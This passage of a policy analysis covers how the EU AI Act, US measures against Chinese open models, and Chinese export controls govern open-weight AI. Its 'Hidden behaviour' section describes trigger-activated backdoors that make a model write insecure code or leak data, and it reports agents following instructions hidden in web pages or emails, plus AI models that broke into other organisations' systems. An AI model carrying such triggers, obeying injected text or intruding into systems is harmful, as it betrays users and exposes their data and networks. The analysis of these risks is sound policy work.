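The model would then be just over the threshold. Meta's announcement doesn't include a token count, so the 40 trillion is only illustrative, but it is plausible because the Commission's examples include two much smaller models trained on 36 trillion tokens. Training Muse Spark Open on 36 trillion tokens would take about 9.1 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold, and further training could push the total above it.

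Developers have to count the computing used for such further training and for generating private training data, including data they throw away. They don't have to count failed experiments or the training of a larger model that they distil into a smaller one. Distillation can therefore produce a strong model with relatively little training that counts.

Efficient training has a similar effect. According to DeepSeek's V3 technical report (2024), the base model for R1 had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That works out to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the threshold, yet R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1. The Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is capable or influential enough.

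The opposite complaint is that the threshold catches too many models. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were expected to pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. France and Germany had already pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The Commission can raise the threshold without a new law.

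A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which may be before training starts. The developer can argue that the model should be exempt because it is well behind the most advanced ones, but it has to supply the evidence, and the duties apply in the meantime. This argument might work for an old or inefficient open model. It would be harder to make for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is close behind the best closed models. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to exempt a model.

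### Duties that assume control

The systemic-risk duties in Article 55 are the same for open and closed models, but some are much harder to fulfil once the weights are public. Developers must keep assessing and reducing risks throughout a model's life, including while people use it. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of its means of doing this, such as monitoring and filters.

People who alter the model mostly have no duties under these rules. The European Commission interprets the Act to mean that someone who modifies a model normally becomes responsible for the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Removing safeguards takes far less computing, so the original developer would probably have to consider, before release, what its model could do without them.

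### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Models already on the market by then, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to:

- demand documents and information from a developer under *Article 91*;
- evaluate a model under Article 92, with access to it if necessary;
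- ask a developer under *Article 93* to comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model;
- fine a developer under Article 101 by up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The €15 million limit applies to any developer with a turnover below €500 million. Under Article 93 the Commission requests measures, but it can fine a developer that refuses. Before requesting a measure, it may hold talks with the developer and make any promises to reduce a systemic risk binding. The clause on withdrawal doesn't mention systemic risk, so as worded it could also cover a smaller open model, such as one whose developer ignored copyright law. But withdrawing a model over a minor breach would be hard to justify, because Article 93 requires measures to be "necessary and appropriate".

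The Commission has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

### What a withdrawal order could achieve

In EU product law, withdrawing a product means stopping its supply, while recalling it means getting it back from people who already have it or disabling it. Withdrawal could work reasonably well against a developer that does business in Europe. The developer would have to take down its official download and stop selling access to European customers. Most large companies would probably avoid building new products on the model.

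A recall would achieve much less once people have copied the weights. Article 93 covers only providers, and the European Commission treats the developer that uploads a model as its provider, not the website that stores it. The Commission would therefore need Hugging Face's cooperation, or some other legal power, to have copies uploaded by other people removed from the site.

How well an order worked against a developer with no European office would depend on what else the developer had to lose in Europe. Alibaba has customers there, including Siemens, which is building Qwen into its product-management software, according to Zhang Ying's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026). A laboratory that only posts free weights from abroad could ignore both the order and the fine. It might also have no European representative to receive them. Foreign developers of systemic-risk models must appoint one, but a developer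 willing to ignore a withdrawal order could ignore that duty too.

### Investigations and models kept out of Europe

By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced an investigation of any open-weight model or ordered anyone to withdraw one. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Zhang writes in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) that more than thirty companies received them and that the Commission did not publish a full list of recipients. Some of them may well publish open weights.

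The requests that became public concern two closed developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that legal experts dispute whether the Act covers those incidents. One difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market. An open developer can't rely on that exception after publishing the weights, because uploading a model for download in Europe puts it on the market.

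Some developers have excluded Europeans from open releases. Tencent's 2024 licence for its Hunyuan-Large model does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Meta's terms for the multimodal Llama 3.2 models, and later for Llama 4, gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, though Europeans could use products that others built with the models. Meta had told Axios in July 2024 that European regulation was too unpredictable. Its complaint then was about data protection law and training on Europeans' data, not misuse.

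The AI Act could make such exclusions more common. If a developer clearly excludes the EU, the European Commission does not treat the developer as the model's provider there. A European company that builds the model into a product and sells it becomes the provider instead. For a systemic-risk model, that company would have to evaluate and reduce the risks of a model it did not make, so most companies would presumably choose another. People could still download the weights, but European businesses would have trouble using them lawfully.

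Muse Spark 1.3 is a more ambiguous case. When Meta released it as a closed service on 2 September 2026, the company had not decided whether to publish the weights, though it still planned to publish those of version 1.2 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). Six weeks later, Meta released version 1.2 as Muse Spark Open but had still said nothing about opening 1.3. In *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed* (2026), Constantin argues that the Act's exemption rewards companies for opening weaker models while keeping stronger ones closed.

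European law is a weak explanation for Meta's behaviour. Muse Spark Open's licence probably disqualifies it from the exemption, and keeping 1.3 closed doesn't spare Meta the systemic-risk duties if it offers the model in Europe. When Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, explained why the company generally keeps its strongest models closed, he cited safety and capabilities and did not mention European law.

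### A fair condition or a reason to leave

Supporters of the systemic-risk duties can point out that the duties don't cover most open models and apply equally to closed models of the same class. Özcan and colleagues warn against a two-tier system in which regulators examine closed models rigorously while equally capable open ones get little oversight. Since an open release is hard to correct, it makes sense to evaluate the model first. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, from the same think tank, adds that one serious misuse incident could provoke restrictions that endanger openness altogether. On this view, evaluating the strongest models now protects open release in the long run.

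One argument against the duties is that a closed developer can pay for compliance from its European subscriptions, whereas an open developer may earn almost nothing from Europeans who download its model. An open developer also faces more legal uncertainty, since nobody yet knows what the Commission will accept as adequate mitigation for a model that anyone can alter. It might reasonably exclude Europe, publish only smaller models, or sell access without releasing the weights. Excluding Europe would hurt Europeans most, because Mistral, Europe's leading developer, is six to twelve months behind the best American and Chinese systems by CFG's estimate.

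Closing a model reduces a developer's legal duties less than this argument suggests. Selling access through an API counts as placing a model on the market, and *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that even models a company never releases may fall under the Act. Closing a model does make its risks easier to manage and brings in revenue. But a developer that mainly wants to avoid European duties would do better to leave Europe than to close its model.

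So far, enforcement has not stopped developers from publishing strong open models. Meta, Moonshot and Amazon all did so between October and December 2026, after the Commission's new powers took effect. Four months is too short to rule out a later effect, especially as the Commission has not yet shown how it would judge the safeguards of an open systemic-risk model.

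## The case for shutting Chinese open models out of the American market

Some American politicians and officials accept open-weight models in general but object to Chinese ones. They want to stop or discourage American companies and public agencies from using models such as Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek. Their proposals target models by country of origin rather than mainly by capability, as European law does. The proposals would still affect many of the open-weight models in use, because Chinese developers publish most of the strongest ones.

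### The Kimi K3 episode

The dispute began before Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused organisations based mainly in China of "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models, according to *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distilling of AI Models*. That month the State Department also told its embassies to draw attention to alleged theft by Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot, according to a Reuters report cited by Quartz (2026).

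Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July and ranked it behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in overall ability. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) explains that customers could use the model immediately, but the company held back the weights until 27 July. That gave Washington eleven days to react before anyone could download it.

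On 20 July Axios reported that officials were looking for ways to make it harder for American companies to use Chinese models, without necessarily banning them. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) lists regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings among the options. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the government would examine prominent Chinese open-weight models for stolen intellectual property and could sanction their developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*.

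On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He wrote that the company had built an internal distillation platform that switched between several methods of access to avoid detection, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology*. He also alleged that Moonshot had obtained servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand, according to the Japanese technology site PC Watch. Bessent wrote on X that "open source is not open season on American IP" and that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table".

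Moonshot still published the weights on schedule, and American inference providers began to sell access. In early August, after the White House had left open models out of its review framework, its approach to Chinese open models was still "far from resolved", according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. Zhou (2026) points out in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the government had put no Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro three weeks later.

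The main binding measure from these months concerns a different company, DeepSeek. On 24 July, three days before K3's weights came out, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. Nagle (2026) reports in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* that the department did not make the order public until October.

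### Unfair copying

Supporters of restriction argue that Chinese developers are competing with American companies by copying them. An American developer pays for the research, data and computing behind a new ability, and a rival can then distil the finished model at much lower cost and give the result away. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI have all reported distillation that broke their terms of service, according to America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American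 AI*.

The administration objects only to some distillation. Kratsios called the legitimate kind vital to open innovation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that he and his colleagues treat small-scale or authorised distillation as normal, and large-scale distillation through fake accounts or evasion as theft. The distinction depends on how a developer obtained the answers, which nobody can tell from the finished weights. The best evidence is probably in account records held by the American companies, which compete with the accused developers.

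China's Ministry of Commerce denied the accusation against Chinese companies and said that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The claim about distillation is true but doesn't answer the complaint about fraudulent accounts. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman was more cautious than the White House, saying it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's.

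Even if Moonshot did what Kratsios alleges, shutting K3 out of the American market would only reduce the reward for copying. Developers can make the copying itself harder. In October Anthropic introduced a system to detect mass extraction, stopped users from editing the conversation history to draw out the model's reasoning, and began to charge for some malicious requests that return nothing useful. According to Zhou, the company estimates that these measures cut the reasoning text copiers could extract by 90 to 99 percent. Anthropic lost some revenue as a result, and it warned that copiers would move to other American services unless those services adopted similar defences. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suggested that such defences could reduce the need for the government to step in.

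### Dependence on a rival

The argument about dependence would hold even if Chinese developers had copied nothing. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open models. The two chairmen compare these models with equipment from Huawei and ZTE, the Chinese telecommunications companies. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove and replace it.

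The chairmen think AI models could be harder to remove, because companies adapt them, rename them and build them into other products. They also expect the low prices to end. Leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money while receiving support from state funds and subsidised computing, and some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Researchers at a Chinese state academy describe the strategy as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, briefed the investigators. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that these companies were using Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

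The comparison with Huawei is weaker in one respect, because a company that has downloaded a model's weights can keep running them whatever Beijing or the developer does next. Another inference provider can also take over the hosting. Users could still lose access to better versions, which would matter a good deal to a company competing at the frontier but less to one that uses a model to sort customer complaints.

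### Hidden behaviour

A developer could train a model to behave normally until it meets a particular phrase or situation, and then to write insecure code or leak information. Ordinary tests would miss this unless they happened to include the trigger, and no one can yet reliably find it by inspecting the weights. The House chairmen warn that Chinese models may differ from others in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. Their argument is partly about how much harm a mistake could do, since a company may give one model access to its customer records, code and internal network.

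The public evidence that Chinese models have weaker defences is stronger than the evidence of sabotage. Agents built on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions, according to a June 2026 report by the think tank CNAS that The Washington Times (2026) describes. An attacker could exploit this by hiding instructions in a web page or an email that the agent reads. This flaw is a good reason to keep the model away from sensitive systems, even if DeepSeek did not intend it. CNAS (2026) similarly argues that wide use of Chinese models gives Chinese intelligence more to attack "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

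Some other complaints apply mainly to DeepSeek's app. The House Select Committee on the CCP found in an earlier investigation that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a Chinese military company. A business that runs the weights on its own machines does not have to send DeepSeek any data. The committee also found that DeepSeek covertly alters answers to suit Chinese propaganda. Running the model privately may not fix this, because training can build political bias into the weights.

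### Lost revenue

If cheap Chinese models cut into American labs' sales, the labs will have less money for their next models. Anyone who believes the United States must stay ahead of China could see this as a security problem as well as a commercial one. The House committees found that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving adoption of Chinese models, and that the United States lacked a competitive open-weight alternative at a similar price.

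However, the same low prices benefit every American company that buys AI. The revenue argument applies to any cheap open model, including Amazon's Ergo, so anyone who wants to exclude only Chinese models must also rely on the arguments about copying and dependence.

### What each measure would reach

American exporters need a licence to supply controlled goods, software or technology to foreign organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Listing Moonshot would make it harder for the company to buy American hardware or receive unpublished technical help. The list does not control downloads from a listed firm, although Axios reported that a listing would effectively cut off American access to a laboratory's models. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, is already on the list, and its weights are still public. The House chairmen report that the US National Institute of Standards and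 Technology identified Zhipu's newest model as the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks. A listing could still deter cautious companies that mistook it for a ban or expected one to follow.

Financial sanctions would do more. If the Treasury blocked Moonshot, Americans could not invest in it, pay for its API or buy a commercial licence from it. But sanctions might not stop free downloads. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the 1977 law behind most American sanctions, does not let the president regulate or prohibit imports of "information or informational materials", whether commercial or not. The law's examples include publications, films and CD-ROMs. A court might count published weights as information, because they are a file anyone can copy, or it might decide that they work more like a machine than a book. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exemption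 when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok.

If the exemption does cover weights, sanctions could cut Moonshot's revenue without ending American use of its model. American customers would have to leave Moonshot's own paid service, but they could move to an American inference provider running the same model, as long as that provider paid Moonshot nothing.

The Treasury could also use the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which targets the theft of trade secrets. It first did so in February 2026, against a Russian broker, Sergey Zelenyuk, and his company Operation Zero. They had bought and sold hacking tools that an employee stole from an American defence contractor, according to cryptonewz (2026). A case against Moonshot would be harder to make, because Anthropic sells Fable's answers to the public. The Treasury would have to show that collecting them in bulk,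 perhaps under false names, amounted to stealing a trade secret.

A separate Commerce Department power comes closest to a ban on business use. Under a 2019 executive order, the department can prohibit transactions in information technology from companies under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction if they pose an unacceptable security risk. The department's rules count installing and using a product as transactions, as well as buying it. In 2024 it used this power to stop the Russian company Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the United States, though it did not penalise customers who kept using their copies. An order against Kimi could bar American inference providers from offering the model and American companies from building it into products. But the power rests on the same 1977 law, so opponents could again invoke the exemption for informational materials. Congress could avoid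 that problem by passing a new law, as it did for TikTok in 2024.

Hosting liability would make American companies legally responsible for security breaches caused by the Chinese models they host. Axios reported that in 2025 the administration considered an executive order that would let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for resulting breaches. Lawfare lists hosting liability among the ideas in dispute after K3's launch. No inference provider could honestly guarantee that a model has no hidden flaws, so many would probably stop offering Chinese models. Users of very large models such as K3 would lose the most. It is unclear whether "hosting" would include storing files for download, as Hugging Face does.

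Procurement bans restrict what the government buys and uses. DHS issued its DeepSeek order under a 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains. The secretaries of defence and homeland security and the director of national intelligence can all issue such orders, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). The DHS order covers DeepSeek's own products and other companies' products built on its models. Agencies must remove them at once or apply to CISA within 60 days for an exception, giving a compelling reason. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) reports that the order does not stop private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek.

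A ban of this kind can also affect customers outside the government. A software company that sells to both federal agencies and private customers may drop the Chinese model entirely rather than maintain two versions of its product. Zhou expects defence contractors and regulated industries to be similarly cautious.

### Bills and bans so far

Congress and the states have focused on government use of Chinese models. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 goes furthest. It names ten Chinese companies and covers "derivative models", which get much of their weights or training material from a restricted model through methods such as fine-tuning or distillation. An American company's fine-tuned copy of Qwen would therefore be covered, though officials might struggle to identify it. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the bill that the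 Senate Armed Services Committee approved with the one the full House passed.

| Measure | What it covers | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 law | DeepSeek in intelligence agencies' national security systems | In force |
| DHS order 2026-01 | DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies | In force; published October 2026 |
| Section 1651, Senate defence bill for 2027 | Chinese models and their derivatives in the Department of Defense | Approved in committee; not law in mid-October 2026 |
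| China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670) | Federal use of models from "foreign entities of concern", and of software built on them | Introduced 1 October 2026 |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) | Penalties for foreign firms that extract abilities from American models | Introduced in the House in 2026 |
| S. 765 | DeepSeek in executive agencies | Introduced; the DHS order now does much the same |
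| Virginia, Texas and New York bans | DeepSeek on state government devices | Issued by the executive branch |
| Georgia SB 104 and Kansas HB 2313 | DeepSeek and other Chinese models on state government devices | Introduced; LexBlog reported both as under consideration |

Virginia's order also bars anyone from using DeepSeek through the state's wireless networks, but none of the state measures stops a private company from using a Chinese model on its own equipment.

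The House committees made 12 recommendations in November, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power grids. The committees also recommended that companies keep an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, and that the government support American open-weight models. If Congress adopted the infrastructure proposal, the ban would apply even to private companies that sell nothing to the government.

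### Security, commercial and misuse reasons

The measures have different justifications, even when the same politicians support several of them. DHS cited security reasons for its DeepSeek order, mainly the transfer of government data to China and possible malware. Bessent and Kratsios based their threats on intellectual property theft, a commercial complaint that also involves security. Neither justification depends on models helping criminals.

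The House chairmen add the risk of misuse to their earlier arguments about copying and dependence. They warn that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars of computing. They also describe breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

Misuse is at most a supporting reason for this route. If it were the main reason, the restrictions would also apply to American open models of similar ability, since a criminal can remove the safeguards from Ergo too. None of the measures above covers those models, and the administration has repeatedly said that it supports open-weight AI. On 23 July, the day after Kratsios's accusation, American and British government testers found K3 well behind other frontier models at cyberattacks, and Bessent's threat of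 sanctions did not depend on their result.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei objects to a ban on business use because he thinks legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers. The South Korean case fits this objection, since forbidding DoorDash to use Chinese models would not have hindered the attacker.

This is a good reply to the misuse argument but not to the security one. If the worry is that a model will leak a company's data or write flawed code, legitimate businesses are the users the government would want to protect. A rule for power companies or defence contractors could work reasonably well, because they are easy to identify and mostly obey the law. The case for restricting a food delivery company's chatbot is much weaker.

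### The charge of protectionism

Critics see the security case as a pretext for protecting American laboratories from cheaper rivals. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of "abusing administrative means to suppress Chinese enterprises", according to *China firmly opposes US sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Sacks and others made a similar charge against Anthropic. Axios reported that Amodei conceded a ban would protect the company from competition but said this had never been his goal.

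The companies on the other side have interests too. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants the United States to embrace Chinese AI. Cheap open models increase demand for Nvidia's chips. The administration has not simply protected the closed laboratories, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that it seemed to fear a "closed AI oligopoly" more than Chinese competition.

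The scope of a measure is better evidence of protectionism than its supporters' motives. Penalizing a company shown to have used fake accounts would address the complaint about copying. A ban on all Chinese models would also punish developers that had copied nothing, and American businesses would pay higher prices. Security could justify a ban that broad at the Department of Defense, where a hidden flaw might be disastrous. The same ban would be hard to justify for every private company, particularly while the best American open models trail the best Chinese ones.

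## The case that Beijing will hold back China's best models

The Chinese government could prevent new Chinese open models from being released at all, while an American ban would only cut them off from some of their users. Most Chinese laboratories publish their models' weights, as Luong (2026) told a US congressional commission in *Two Loops*. Before the weights are published, Beijing can stop a release by law or by a quiet instruction. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, is certain that Beijing has this power. He infers that officials did not see the release of DeepSeek V4, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, and he asks what might change their minds.

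A halt would not affect copies that people have already downloaded. By Raschka's estimates, users elsewhere would at first lose roughly three months of progress, the gap between the best Chinese and American open models. The loss would probably grow because the remaining open developers would face much less competition.

### The Commerce Ministry's talks

In early July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The report, carried by The Straits Times as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), relies on three unnamed people familiar with the discussions. The Ministry of Commerce, which oversees exports, led the meetings, and officials from the state planning agency attended. The companies present included Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known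 as Z.ai).

Two of the sources said that the participants discussed limits on both closed and more open models. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear when or whether they would take effect. One source said that officials also discussed restricting who can fund AI start-ups and making any leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offence under China's national security law. The theft proposal matters mainly for models that stay closed, because anyone can download open weights.

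Two sources said that officials were deeply worried about Mythos, Anthropic's model for cybersecurity work, because Washington might use it against China. Holding back Chinese models would not stop Mythos. It would make more sense if officials wanted a Chinese equivalent and meant to keep it for themselves, and Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, has said that China needs its own Mythos. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, gives a different motive, which is growing concern about what China's own models can do in cyberattacks.

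Beijing had already shown that it would accept some commercial damage to keep AI technology at home. In April the planning agency ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. In June the authorities tightened their control of overseas deals involving Chinese technology and data.

### Xi's July speech

On 17 July, the day after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai and said that countries must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers concluded that China had committed itself to open weights whatever the risks.

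Webster thinks they read too much into one line. The line came under the first of Xi's four "views" on international AI development, and in the second he called for stronger awareness of risk and for keeping AI secure and controllable. He also ended the speech by urging better measures against loss of control. Chinese officials use "control" more broadly than people who worry about an AI system acting on its own, but Webster expects Xi would want to avoid that kind of loss of control too.

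The phrase "open source and openness" also predates the present dispute. It comes from a 2017 national AI plan, whose drafters could not have had today's language models in mind. The pairing of openness with security follows an old pattern. In 2014 Xi called development the foundation of security and security a precondition of development, and China's 2023 regulation on generative AI commits the state to equal emphasis on both. The speech therefore gives officials grounds to allow the next release or to stop it.

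### What China would lose

According to Webster, China gains a good deal from open release. DeepSeek's R1 showed that China was not as far behind as most people had thought, and Alibaba's Qwen models put Chinese technology into everyday use abroad, which may bring customers to Chinese cloud companies. A famous open model helps a start-up attract investors and staff. Cheap models also challenge the high prices of American developers, which may please officials who resent American limits on chip sales.

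Openness also helps a country that is short of chips. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power. In 2025 America's four biggest technology companies invested at least $350 billion in AI, against less than $40 billion for China's biggest. If a developer publishes its weights, companies abroad can run the model on their own chips and programmers everywhere can improve it. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their products to the model. They badly need to if Liang is right that it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

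The diplomatic gains are harder to measure. At the Shanghai conference, 29 countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, through which Beijing promises to help developing countries catch up in AI. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries that adopt Chinese open models will naturally accept the technical standards and rules that come with them.

Some companies would lose foreign customers if they closed their models. Li Zixuan, a product director at Zhipu, said that Americans "just don't accept your API" when a Chinese company offers one, so Zhipu had to be open to enter that market. Customers that refuse to send data to a Chinese company can still run Zhipu's weights on their own machines. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, industry participants reportedly warned regulators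 that tighter controls could slow innovation and limit adoption abroad.

These are good reasons not to end open release altogether, but weaker reasons to publish the best model each time, because a model six months behind the frontier would still suit most businesses and most governments in developing countries. Beijing could hold back only the top tier and still keep much of its influence.

Cheung and Wang add that open weights suit China's idea of security. Government offices, banks and the army can run a model offline on secret data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. That explains why officials want Chinese institutions to have the weights, but a developer could supply them privately without releasing them publicly.

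### Which risks might change officials' minds

Webster doubts the common prediction that Beijing will restrict open models once they help dissidents evade censorship and organise a revolt. Anyone trying to reach large numbers of Chinese people has to use platforms with several layers of identity checks and surveillance, so the authorities could probably trace them. Developers also train the models to observe some political limits, and the most capable models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. He also argues that discontent too widespread for the police to contain would threaten the Party with or without AI.

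Webster's conclusion probably holds, although two of these points are weaker than they look. Fine-tuning can remove political training just as it removes other safeguards, and a smaller model such as Qwen3.8-27B runs on a desktop computer. But a dissident with an uncensored model would still have to get its output past the surveillance.

He takes cyberattacks more seriously. The danger open models pose to Chinese networks could eventually outweigh the benefits of releasing them, though the releases so far suggest that officials don't think this has happened. Mark Witzke, who studies technology policy at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) of the South China Morning Post that China may make "the same calculation as the US" as its open models approach the cyber and biological risks of Mythos.

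A senior engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most people lack the computing power to use the largest models on a scale that would threaten China's security, and that the one country that has it, the United States, already has stronger models. Zhipu benefits from this view, and a criminal gang could rent enough chips to do harm without threatening the state. The point about the United States also holds only while China is behind. If a Chinese laboratory took the lead, publishing its best model would give the American government a stronger model than it had before.

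### Proposals for tiers

Chinese legal scholars have been working on a compromise. In May the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court held a roundtable on open-source AI, where Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

- Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only file a notice with the regulator.
- Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment.
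- Developers would in principle keep core technology that bears on national security closed, or open it only within strict limits.

Huang Li, another scholar, wants a list of models that developers may not publish. The list would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make components of biological or chemical weapons, or find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the part about computer flaws would cover most strong coding models.

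None of this was law when Cheung and Wang wrote in August. Zhou Hui, who also favours tiers, led the drafting of a Model Law on Artificial Intelligence, but it is an academic text meant as a reference for future legislation. Neither the legislature nor the cabinet asked for it. The government has moved faster with export controls, which do not require a new AI law.

### The October export list

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a plan to add 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports (商务部, 2026). Companies may not export banned technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones. The catalogue's rules already allow restrictions that protect human health or safety (translated by CSET, 2025).

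The plan would ban exports of models trained on "core data", a Chinese legal category for the most sensitive information, and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. Other criteria concern scale and ability. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, mentions more than 10²⁶ training operations, more than 2 trillion parameters, and abilities among the top ten in the world. Kimi K3 is over the size limit, with 2.8 trillion parameters, but Moonshot has already published it.

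Under the export controls, a company that open-sources an AI technology would receive an automatic licence, and the ministry's spokesperson said it could in most cases export as soon as it had filed. 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report by a Chinese business news service, confirms that this applies to future releases and that models already published fall outside the controls.

The American exclusion for published models lets a developer upload weights without export permission, because uploading them counts as publishing. The Chinese plan is stricter on this point. It exempts a model only after publication, so the developer must deal with the government first, even if approval is a formality.

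| Tool | Status | Could it stop free publication? |
|---|---|---|
| Export catalogue | Draft; comments closed 15 November 2026 | Yes, though most open releases would get an automatic licence |
| Registration before export | In force since 16 October 2026 | It gives officials notice of a release |
| Security assessment of frontier models | Scholars' proposal | Yes, if a model failed |
| Rules on generative-AI services | In force since 2023 | Probably not; they mainly govern services offered in China |
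| National security offence for leaks and theft | Raised in the ministry's talks | No, if the developer publishes its own weights |
| Direct instruction to a company | Available at any time | Yes |

An automatic licence presumably can't help with a banned technology, and the plan is vague about what it would ban. It would ban technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI, and restrict technology for using AI to find software flaws. Any good coding model can do some of both. If officials applied these entries only to specialised hacking tools, open release could continue much as before, but a broader reading would let them block the open release of almost any frontier model.

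The ministry also says it will keep adjusting the catalogue, so it could later drop the automatic licence for the strongest models. Catherine Thorbecke similarly argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the outflow, though it is not doing so now.

### Releases since Kimi K3

Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they export any of the listed technologies, and they decide for themselves whether their technology is covered. The registration form requires them to name the recipient, the destination country and the intended use, which is easier to do for a sale than for a public download.

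Within a week, Yuyuan Tantian wrote that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and then open-sourced their technology and licensed it abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) gives an English version in which the companies obtained "rights", which sounds like official approval. The Chinese wording describes only a completed registration followed by release. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' requests for comment.

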